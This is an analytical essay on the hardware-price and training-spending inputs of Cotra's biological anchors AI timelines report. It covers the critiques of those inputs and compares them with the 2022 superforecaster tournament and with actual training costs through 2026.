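OpenAI's total spending on computing also grew more slowly than Carey's path. Brockman, by then its president, testified in 2026 that the company had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz 2026). That implies that spending doubled about every ten months, while the cost of the largest experiment on Carey's path doubles every four or five months. The totals cover all of OpenAI's computing, including serving its users, so they do not measure how fast the cost of a single run grew.

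In 2022 Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated Carey's analysis with a six-month doubling time and found that growth could continue for about 8, 12 or 18 more years. The longer periods assume faster progress in hardware, including specialised chips. Epoch AI gave the three cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5% respectively. All three results follow from Carey's starting cost and government ceiling when the rates are subtracted correctly, so Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated his error.

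Epoch AI used these limits to simulate future growth in training compute, with growth gradually returning to the pace of Moore's law. The central projection for the largest training run in 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training Grok 4 that year took roughly six times as much, which was within about 12% of Carey's threshold for 18 years of human brain activity. This was seven years after his post, and the trend would have reached that level in about half the time.

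## How the biological anchors report set its hardware and spending inputs

Carey only needed to estimate when larger training runs would become unaffordable. Cotra's model compares a budget with a compute requirement in every year up to 2100, so she had to choose how fast the price of compute would fall, how fast spending on a single run would grow, and where each would level off.

Cotra drew on recorded trends to set the halving time for hardware prices and the growth in spending up to 2025. She based later spending growth and both ceilings on company finances, past megaprojects and her own judgement.

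| Input | Value in the 2020 draft | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | Rental price of a V100 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | Compromise between recent and older trends |
| Highest FLOP per dollar | 10^24 | Judgement about future kinds of hardware |
| Cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | Recent growth and company resources |
| Doubling time of that cost from 2025 | 2 years | Company cash and borrowing |
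| Most that anyone would spend on one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Manhattan Project and Apollo programme |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year | US average over recent decades |

Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement. She called her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms "much more tentative and unstable" and urged readers to enter their own in a template spreadsheet. Barnett quotes this passage in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022).

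### The 2.5-year halving time

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. She described this as slower than Moore's law, which she took to mean a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s. The assumed rate was faster than growth from about 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years.

She gave three reasons for choosing a rate in between. Other things being equal, the recent trend was the better guide, and it probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, so she did not think it made sense to extend a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was much more powerful than the V100, which fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better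 than one of 3.5.

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time gives the recent, slower trend about 70% of the weight and Moore's law about 30%. The recent trend's doubling time of 3.5 years is equivalent to 0.29 doublings a year, and Moore's law is equivalent to 0.67, using 1.5 years, the middle of her range. Her own rate is 0.40, which is 30% of the way from the slower rate to the faster one.

From 2025 to 2040, FLOP per dollar would grow by a factor of about 20 at the slow rate, 64 at Cotra's rate and about 1,000 at the fast rate.

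The older price records give some support to her argument that slow progress in one decade need not continue. At the rate Nordhaus measured for 1975–85, computing power per dollar would double every 3.2 years, about as fast as in 2008–2018. In the decade after 1985, the doubling time fell to less than a year. However, the earlier slowdown may have come from a change in the mix of computers on sale, in which case it is weak evidence of how the technology recovers.

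The A100 is weaker evidence, since a single new chip can be well above the trend without changing it.

Cotra may also have underestimated recent growth in price-performance. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu noted that their doubling time of 2.46 years was close to her 2.5. If their figure is a fair measure of the years Cotra had in mind, growth had slowed less than she thought, and her upward adjustment roughly cancelled the error. The doubling time for the best-value GPU of each month was further from hers, at 2.95 years.

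### Where the 2008–2018 trend came from

Barnett and Epoch AI both quote Cotra's sentence giving a doubling time of three to four years for the period from 2008 to 2018, but neither quotation includes a source for that figure. An obvious candidate is the AI Impacts post *Price performance Moore’s Law seems slow*, which estimated that computing had recently taken about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, a doubling time of 3.6 years. The Passmark data behind that estimate gave 3.7 years. Both figures are close to the 3.5 years that Cotra used as shorthand for the recent trend.

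Other estimates fit Cotra's figure equally well, so a match doesn't prove that Cotra took it from AI Impacts. Bergal's release prices, which run from late 2007 to January 2020, imply a doubling time of 3.8 years. Barnett cites the Median Group's estimate that prices halved about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade. The Median Group published its analysis in 2018, the year Cotra's period ends, whereas AI Impacts' first GPU study ends in 2017.

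The Median Group's figure is unclear because Epoch AI lists it as 1.5 years, which differs from the figure Barnett gives. Barnett and Epoch AI may have used different versions of the analysis or different parts of the same curve.

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart from Cotra's report that divides the history of computing into mechanical, relay, vacuum tube, transistor and integrated circuit machines. Kurzweil's well-known chart of computing per dollar uses the same kind of division. The similarity suggests that Cotra's argument about changes in hardware drew partly on Kurzweil's version of the record, which shares data with several of the series that AI Impacts reviewed.

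Heim also notes that Cotra's forecast gain of about six orders of magnitude by 2100 is half the gain between the 1960s and the 2020s. Twelve orders of magnitude in 60 years is one every five years, which matches the long-run rate AI Impacts reported for MIPS, though Cotra could have got this number elsewhere.

Cotra's sources are much better documented for algorithmic progress than for hardware prices. She names the study by Hernandez and Brown as her main source on algorithmic progress and explains that she adjusted its halving time upwards. AI Impacts' influence on her hardware price forecast is plausible but undocumented. If she did use its figure of 3.7 years per doubling, she changed it substantially. At that rate, FLOP per dollar would grow about 17-fold from 2025 to 2040, roughly a quarter of the growth in her forecast.

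### A 144-fold improvement from known sources

Cotra also estimated future prices from the bottom up. According to Heim's summary of her appendix, five improvements could together make compute about 144 times cheaper over roughly 20 years.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Development costs spread over more chips as designs change more slowly | 2 |
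| Purchase price spread over a longer useful life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 144 |

The gain from chips designed for deep learning would come within five to ten years. Some later gains depend on chips improving more slowly. When a new design appears every two years, the manufacturer has to recover its development costs quickly, and the buyer's hardware soon becomes obsolete. If designs stayed competitive for longer, the costs of development and of the hardware itself would be spread over more computation. Heim concludes that hardware would first get better and then cheaper, so a slowdown in chip technology would not immediately stop prices from falling.

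A 144-fold improvement over 20 years is 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.8 years. Cotra chose a slightly faster rate, which would give a 256-fold improvement over the same period. The difference is small given how rough the factors are. But the estimate depends heavily on the savings from slower design changes and larger scale. Without them, the transistor and chip-design factors give only an 18-fold improvement, or one doubling every 4.8 years, which is slower than the trend she thought had held since 2008.

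The bottom-up estimate also covers only a small part of the forecast. Its 144-fold improvement would raise the 2020 figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 1.4 × 10^19. Reaching the ceiling of 10^24 takes a further 70,000-fold improvement, or 4.8 of the 7 orders of magnitude between 2020 and the ceiling.

Cotra expected this part to come from unforeseen improvements to silicon chips and from new kinds of hardware. She thought optical computing was the closest, because some companies were already working on it. Three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing seemed further off. She argued that at least one such development would probably push prices below the level at which silicon would otherwise plateau. This supports a ceiling above 10^19, but does not determine whether it should be 10^21 or 10^24.

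If FLOP per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would rise from 4 × 10^17 in 2025 to the ceiling of 10^24 in 2078. Cotra's forecast instead levels off gradually. On a standard logistic curve, FLOP per dollar would be about half the ceiling in 2078 and close to the ceiling by 2100.

Cotra acknowledged that she had put little work into these numbers. She considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report, according to the extracts in Hadshar. Other inputs were more uncertain in absolute terms, but a forecaster could easily have improved this one. Semiconductor professionals regularly write detailed forecasts of hardware costs, but Cotra had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts on the question. She expected that talking to one could easily change her mind. The forecast seemed most solid to her until about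 2040, well before it reaches its ceiling.

### From $1 million to $1 billion

Cotra's starting point for spending was AlphaStar, whose training compute she put at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is between the lower two of the three estimates in the discussion of Lyzhov's post. At her 2020 price for compute, the training run cost $1.3 million. Heim describes it as the most expensive run in a published paper at the time, but GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, had used 2.4 times as much compute.

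Cotra then assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months for five years. She wrote that the $1 billion figure "would require" doubling spending about every six months, and that this was consistent with her understanding of the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. So she derived the six-month doubling time from the two endpoints and used the recent trend to check that it was plausible.

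Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, identifies OpenAI's 2018 post as the source for the recent pace, though the article gives OpenAI's doubling time as 3.6 months, not 3.4. The sentence it quotes from Cotra doesn't mention OpenAI, but the attribution is credible because the post was the best-known evidence on the subject and one of its authors advised Cotra on her report.

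However, Cotra needed a growth rate for spending, and OpenAI had measured compute. If hardware improved at AI Impacts' rate for GPUs, it contributed about 0.3 of the 3.5 doublings a year in OpenAI's trend. Spending would account for the other 3.2, which means it doubled in less than four months. A six-month doubling time was therefore a cautious reading of OpenAI's data, at a little over 60% of that growth rate.

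It was a less cautious reading of the two years before the report, because Cotra's estimate for AlphaStar (2019) is slightly below Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero (2017). The "recent pace" is accurate only for the years up to 2017.

Cotra's forecasts were about the largest training run that anyone had completed, published or not. She guessed that some unreleased or proprietary model, perhaps one behind Google Translate or Google Assistant, had already used two to eight times as much compute as AlphaStar, at a cost of $2–8 million. She also expected a considerable delay between the first run of a given size and the first published run of that size.

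The six-month doubling time is based on a published run in 2020 and a possibly unpublished one in 2025. If unpublished runs count in 2025, they should also count in 2020. Spending would then have to double only every 6.7 to 8.6 months to grow from $2–8 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, a total of seven to nine doublings.

Cotra also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. This is a doubling every six months, but from a much higher starting point than $1 million. At that pace, spending would have reached $1 billion in late 2023, so her figure for 2025 left room for growth to slow.

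Her argument about company resources does not depend on any trend. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run, even if it produced only promising research or a modest commercial benefit. That is most of the way to $1 billion, and her conservative forecast was $300 million. In 2022 she considered a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely because technology stocks had fallen.

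### From $1 billion to 1% of GDP

For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated spending differently. She assumed that a company had already spent about $1 billion on a training run and now had the prospect of training a transformative model, an enormous incentive. She then asked how much money it could raise.

At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A small number of executives could in theory decide to spend this money. Apple also had more than $100 billion, and Cotra thought it or a similar company could move into AI over five to ten years.

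A company could also borrow. The large technology companies each had a market value of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them was unlikely to be able to borrow much more than its market value for a single risky project, but might manage 10–50% of that value, which would add $100–500 billion. She expected these companies to become a larger share of the economy if AI kept advancing, and so to be able to raise more by 2040. For that year, she estimated spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

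Only part of this would pay for the final training run. The project would also need staff, data, training environments and smaller experiments, and Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. She settled on $100 billion for that run in 2040.

Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion takes 6.6 doublings. Over 15 years that is one every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. The rounding has some effect, because at exactly two years per doubling, spending passes $100 billion in 2038 and reaches $180 billion in 2040. (Hadshar's comparison lists the doubling time from 2025 as 2.5 years, but also reports that Cotra arrived at two.)

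The estimates behind the $100 billion figure allow a much wider range. The final run would cost $20 billion if it took a tenth of a $200 billion project, and $250 billion if it took half of a $500 billion project. The doubling time would be 3.5 years in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Cotra's doubling time of two years is near the fast end, although these combinations are extremes.

Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, the same share Carey had used for the US government, so spending could eventually grow no faster than that economy. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which by her figures cost 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years.

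Those shares average 0.34% and 0.9% a year, but they cover whole projects, while Cotra's 1% ceiling covers only the compute for one training run. If a whole AI project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a run at the ceiling would put the project at 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is comparable to the two megaprojects, but the high end is far beyond either. According to Heim, Cotra argued for going higher because transformative AI would be worth more economically and strategically.

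In 2020, 1% of US GDP was about $210 billion. With 3% annual growth it would be about $380 billion in 2040, so Cotra's $100 billion is roughly a quarter of the limit. If spending kept doubling every two years, it would reach the limit around 2042, at about $400 billion.

### The discount on OpenAI's trend

The table shows the growth in training compute that Cotra's inputs imply. It holds each rate constant within its period, although the rates in her curves change more gradually.

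| Period | Doublings a year from spending | Doublings a year from cheaper compute | Doubling time of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5 months |
| From 2025 until spending reaches 1% of GDP | 0.5 | 0.4 | 13 months |
| After that, while prices still fall | 0.04 | 0.4 | 27 months |

OpenAI's trend was 3.5 doublings a year. Cotra's inputs give about two-thirds of that rate until 2025 and a quarter of it afterwards.

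If training compute doubled every 3.4 months, it would grow about 205,000-fold in five years. On Cotra's price path, a dollar buys four times as much compute in 2025 as in 2020, so spending would have to grow 51,000-fold. Starting from $1 million, the largest run would cost about $50 billion in 2025, fifty times her figure for that year. Her spending path does not reach $50 billion until about 2036.

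Even this calculation starts below OpenAI's trend line. Lohn and Musser's extrapolation puts the line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, when GPT-3 appeared. That is 17 times the 10^23 FLOP that $1 million buys at Cotra's 2020 price. Matching the line's level as well as its growth rate would have cost almost $900 billion by 2025. Cotra had therefore already accepted that the largest runs had fallen behind the trend, and she also assumed slower growth from then on.

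With $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With $100 billion and 64 times as many FLOP per dollar, a run in 2040 would use 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra told Filan that the lowest of the three neural network anchors is around 10^31 FLOP, so the 2040 run would be within a factor of four of it, before any allowance for better algorithms.

The source of growth also determines which kind of measurement matters in each period. Spending provides 10 of the 12 doublings up to 2025, so an error in the hardware trend has little effect in those years. From 2025 to 2040, spending and cheaper compute contribute about equally. Once spending reaches its limit, almost all further growth comes from falling compute prices, whose forecast Cotra trusted least for that period.

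OpenAI's post is therefore relevant mainly to the first five years, and even for those years Cotra could have defended her figure using company budgets alone. Price trend estimates like those from AI Impacts have less effect at first and much more after 2040.

### Objections to the price forecast

Barnett thought the price forecast was too optimistic. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up robustly within 20 years and stay fast for another 30, and concluded that there was an 80% chance the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

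He found Cotra's argument from the older trend weak and her argument from the A100 weaker still. He found it hard to believe that engineers would suddenly start making much faster progress after a slower decade. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors also used less power, letting manufacturers raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. He also pointed to slower growth in the speed of the world's top supercomputers.

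The end of Dennard scaling mostly limited how fast a processor can run a single sequence of instructions, but training a neural network depends more on how many operations a chip can do in parallel. In reply to Barnett, one commenter suggested that compute for large AI runs could become cheaper faster than compute in general, for at least the next few years and maybe for ten, because of specialised chips, better networking and lower precision. Heim replied that peak speeds and supercomputer rankings were poor guides to the speed of real training. He cited EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, which had named the connections between its chips as the bottleneck for one of its models. Better connections would make training cheaper without changing peak speed per dollar.

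Barnett also expected a newer analysis to show an even slower trend because of the GPU shortage, but Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs, which appeared a few months later, found a faster one.

Although Hobbhahn had co-written that study, he shared Barnett's view of the future for a time. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he called Cotra's hardware forecast too generous and used a halving time of 2.8 years in his own version of the model. This was his only objection that implied a later arrival of AI. In December 2023 he wrote that he had probably been wrong, because he had relied on 32-bit speeds. After accounting for Tensor Cores and the lower precision normal in machine learning, he thought hardware was improving faster than Moore's law.

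This reply to Barnett is strong for the years when manufacturers can still reduce precision and specialise their chips. It is less persuasive for the second half of the century because those gains are limited, as Cotra's own factor of six for specialised chips implies.

Another commenter raised a problem that applies to those later decades. The cost of a leading chip factory had been doubling about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost $17 billion. On these trends, one factory would cost as much as a year of world economic output by about 2080, almost exactly when Cotra's price path, extended at a constant rate, reaches its ceiling. If the fall in prices depended on ever more expensive factories, it would have to slow drastically well before then.

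A reply pointed out that factories had also become more productive, which kept the cost per chip fairly stable, and that manufacturers could build smaller factories. The first commenter, who worked in a related field, answered that smaller factories are much less efficient and that some machines cannot be scaled down. The four-year figure is also uncertain, since another source gave 5.5 years for 2001–2014. But the exchange shows how much the second half of Cotra's forecast relies on a new kind of hardware, or at least a new way of making it.

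At Barnett's slower rate, with prices halving every 3.5 years, FLOP per dollar would still reach the ceiling of 10^24, but in 2099 instead of 2078. This assumes that growth does not slow as it approaches the limit. Someone who thinks compute will never become that cheap has to dispute the ceiling as well as the rate.

Barnett was responding partly to Holden Karnofsky, who had written that, at the report's growth rates, the world would probably go from too little compute for a human-sized model to extremely plentiful compute within a century. Barnett objected that this conclusion followed mainly from the assumption that prices would fall faster than in the previous ten years. In a later exchange, he agreed that one shouldn't change the hardware forecast without adjusting the other inputs. But he doubted that algorithms would improve faster if hardware slowed down, because researchers need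 hardware to test new ideas.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected more broadly that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that this was one of many background assumptions, and that it was still useful to calculate when transformative AI would arrive if they held. His answer is reasonable for dates before about 2040, when most of the growth in compute comes from spending and from improvements that Cotra could list. Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger for later dates.

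### Single values where distributions were needed

Cotra expressed the compute requirement as a probability distribution but used a single number for each growth rate and ceiling. Barnett considered this the main flaw, because the final distribution of dates leaves out uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithms and is therefore too narrow. Hobbhahn made the same criticism of the halving times for prices and for algorithmic progress. He thought they should be distributions that change over time, and widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate.

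The criticism is correct, and Cotra's own statements support it. She said she expected to change her mind easily about hardware, yet she entered 2.5 years in the model as if it were certain. As Barnett acknowledged, she did run a sensitivity analysis with more conservative and more aggressive values, but that shows only how the result changes with the inputs, not how likely each set of inputs is.

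How much the omission matters depends on the year. If the halving time could be anywhere from 2 to 3.5 years, FLOP per dollar would grow between 140-fold and 5,800-fold from 2025 to 2050, a range of 1.6 orders of magnitude. The estimates behind Cotra's spending figure for 2040 allow a range of about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Even combined, these ranges are small compared with the compute requirement, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude, so Barnett's expectation that the final distribution would become much wider seems overstated for the middle of the century.

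The omission matters more to someone who is confident in one of the anchors. If they knew the compute requirement to within a factor of ten, most of their uncertainty about the date would come from the growth rates.

One reply to Barnett was that extra uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so a reader who accepts his criticism should give more weight to transformative AI by 2030. The argument holds if the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical. Barnett would also shift the centre of the price forecast towards slower progress, which would reduce the effect on early dates.

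Barnett also doubted that the report should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Before 2020 he had thought that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his view substantially. Cotra might have agreed, since in 2021 she told Filan that people should have been very uncertain before the report and should remain so after it.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* defended the model as a framework that others could fill with their own numbers. For example, someone who thought data would limit progress more than compute could raise the compute requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. The template spreadsheet makes such changes easy, but it too has only one cell for each growth rate, so a user can replace Cotra's 2.5 years with 3.5 but cannot enter the probability of each.

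Astral Codex Ten later endorsed Hobbhahn's criticism, arguing that if Cotra had used distributions for the growth rates, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified which of them affected the result most. She could then have seen that algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on, deserved more time.

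## How the forecasts compared with later prices and spending

By 2025 the most expensive known training run had cost about half of the $1 billion that Cotra forecast in 2020, but a dollar bought roughly twice as much compute as she expected. These errors nearly cancelled, so the run used almost exactly as much compute as her inputs implied. A group of forecasters who answered similar questions in 2022 had two more years of information, but they expected far less spending and were further off. Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was much faster than she assumed.

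### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast questions about threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar entered their median answers in Cotra's spreadsheet and left its other inputs, including the compute requirement, unchanged.

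| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Conservative to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 (2020) or 3.8 × 10^18 (2022), for 2025 | 7 × 10^17, for 2024 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 7.5 to 2.6 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $10 million to $70 million |
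| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | 11.2 to 6.7 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 3.4 to 1.5 years |

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives about a 46% probability that enough compute to train a transformative model will be affordable by 2050. The probability falls to about 20% with the superforecasters' medians, 7% with their conservative values and 32% with their aggressive values. Using their medians instead of Cotra's inputs moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

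Spending explains most of the difference between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters'. At constant growth rates, Cotra's 2020 inputs imply that the largest run of 2050 would use about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, with spending by then at 1% of US GDP, or about $510 billion. The superforecasters' medians imply a run costing about $275 million and using 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 16,000 times less compute. Spending accounts for 3.3 of these 4.2 orders of magnitude, and the price of compute accounts for the other 0.9. Hadshar also found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest cause of the difference. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress offset some of it, but the model limits the total gain from algorithms to between two and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

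A 16,000-fold difference in compute lowered the probability by only 26 percentage points because Cotra's estimate of the compute required spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The two inputs would matter much more if the requirement were known. If a transformative model needed 10^31 FLOP, it would become affordable in about 2042 with Cotra's inputs and in about 2076 with the superforecasters' inputs, without allowing for better algorithms.

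The superforecasters themselves did not believe the 20% figure. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%, so they evidently disagreed with other parts of the model too. The tournament questions also differed from Cotra's inputs. The hardware question was about the lowest retail price of a gigaFLOPS on a widely used processor, which leaves out bulk discounts and most improvements specific to machine learning. The algorithms question covered only image classification.

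### How forecasters used the early data

The participants worked in teams that wrote summaries of their reasoning. One team cited Carey's post on AI Impacts as a reason to expect low spending. The team noted that OpenAI's trend would bring the cost of an experiment to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could pay, and that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

Both points are correct, but they give little reason to expect spending to stay flat. Carey had shown that costs could not keep growing roughly tenfold a year. If they grew 2.5-fold a year instead, an experiment that cost $10 million would take more than eight years to reach his $20 billion ceiling for a company. That ceiling was three orders of magnitude above the cost of the largest runs at the time, so it barely constrained a forecast for 2024.

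Another team thought training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, because AlphaZero and Google's PaLM were both in that range. Their comparison starts with AlphaZero, one of the AlphaGo family of programs, which used far more compute than other systems of their time. Costs more than doubled between GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022.

Forecasters had worse data for the price question. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question's description. Most of them therefore predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than buyers could already get. The team concluded that its forecast was faulty at every date. Another team complained of "erroneous inputs" from a small pool of forecasters.

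Some teams in the tournament also seem to have used AI Impacts' figures. One team wrote that hardware might return to the long-run trends of tenfold growth every 8 or 4 years, the same two rates that AI Impacts gave on its 2017 page about recent prices. The eight-year rate was the weakest of AI Impacts' long-run estimates. Several teams had also read Cotra's report, and those who expected high spending largely followed her reasoning, so the tournament was not a fully independent check on her inputs.

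Sevilla and colleagues had already published better data on training compute in early 2022. They found that compute doubled every 5.7 months. If compute per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, that trend would take the cost of a training run from GPT-3's $4.6 million to about $1 billion by the end of 2024. Their slower trend for large-scale models gives about $60 million. The superforecasters' median was below both figures.

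This fits a wider pattern in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute later reviewed 38 of its questions with known answers and reported that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while specialists gave 24.6%.

### What the largest training runs cost

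No known training run met Cotra's forecasts of a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. AgentWiki, an unsigned reference site, lists training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3, $12 million for PaLM and $79 million for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is plausible, since 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost that much on A100s at $1.40 an hour and one-third utilization.

| Forecast | Closest known run | Estimated cost |
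|---|---|---|
| Cotra: $20 million by the end of 2020 | GPT-3 (2020) | $2–5 million |
| Cotra: $80 million by the end of 2021 | GPT-4 (finished August 2022) | $79 million |
| Superforecasters: $35 million by the end of 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | $170 million |
| Cotra: $1 billion by 2025 | Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million |

Cotra's forecasts included unpublished runs, so the first two could have been right without anyone outside the company knowing. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but disclosed this only when it released the model in March 2023. Measured against the August date, the $80 million forecast was about eight months early.

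The same disclosure makes the superforecasters' result look worse. While they were still forecasting, GPT-4 had already cost twice their median forecast for the end of 2024. Their question counted unreleased models, but Hadshar found no sign that they had considered this. By 2025, Grok 4 had cost more than their medians imply for 2050.

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. It calculated the cost from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, then from chip depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement supports the cost per hour but not the number of hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

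Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was in 2020 dollars. Adjusted for inflation of about 25%, Grok 4 cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars, so the forecast was 2.5 times too high. It was still closer than the superforecasters' $35 million, which was about five times too low by the end of 2024. Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million was closer than either.

No known training run in 2025 cost as much as $1 billion, so Cotra was right in 2022 to become less confident that one would. But the fall in technology stocks that had prompted her doubt did not hold back spending for long. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

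Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. That is about ten times GPT-4's cost on the same measure, which counts depreciated hardware and energy. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and companies disclose little about their newest ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's total, would cost about $1.4 billion on H100s at $2 an hour each and 40% utilization. A company may well have spent more than $1 billion on a run in 2026 without disclosing it.

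### One run and a company's total spending

Cotra forecast the cost of the compute for one final training run. Companies spend far more than that on data centres, experiments and serving their users, so growth in their total spending is poor evidence about her forecast. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026, much faster than the cost of the most expensive known run.

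The gap is especially large for construction. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the building and its equipment last five years on average, a training run that uses the whole site for three months costs about $2.1 billion, or a little over 5% of the construction cost.

Companies also use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.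 An Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer said that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a large run.

A developer's research spending can rise without a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Even if a tenth of the $9 billion went to final training runs, they would have cost less than $1 billion in total.

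OpenAI spent more than 10 times as much on research compute as on final training runs, not counting salaries and data. Cotra had assumed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. At OpenAI's ratio, a company with $500 billion for a project in 2040 would have less than $50 billion for the final run, less than half the $100 billion Cotra assumed. However, OpenAI's total covers a year of research for several models, so the ratio for a single project could be lower.

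### FLOP per dollar in 2025

The simplest estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2025 is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP divided by its cost of $490 million, or 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. This is probably somewhat too high, because the chips would have had to average 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, well above the 35–46% in other recent runs. The higher speed would be easier to explain if xAI did some of the training with 8-bit numbers.

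| Basis | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| Grok 4, total compute divided by total cost | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| H100 at $2 an hour and 40% utilization | 7.1 × 10^17 |
| Denain and Wu's assumptions for Chinese companies | 1.8 × 10^17 to 8.3 × 10^17 |

Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilization of 15–35%, partly because the H800 chips sold in China have slower memory and connections than the H100. Their range is therefore a better guide to what smaller companies got for their money than to Cotra's input, which describes the developer with the largest training run.

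For that developer, 7 × 10^17 to 10^18 is a reasonable estimate. Cotra's original forecast was about half of this and her revised one was four to five times too high, so the revision made the forecast worse. She had raised her estimate partly because large companies pay less than the rental price she had used, but owning the hardware did not make Grok 4 noticeably cheaper in Epoch AI's calculation.

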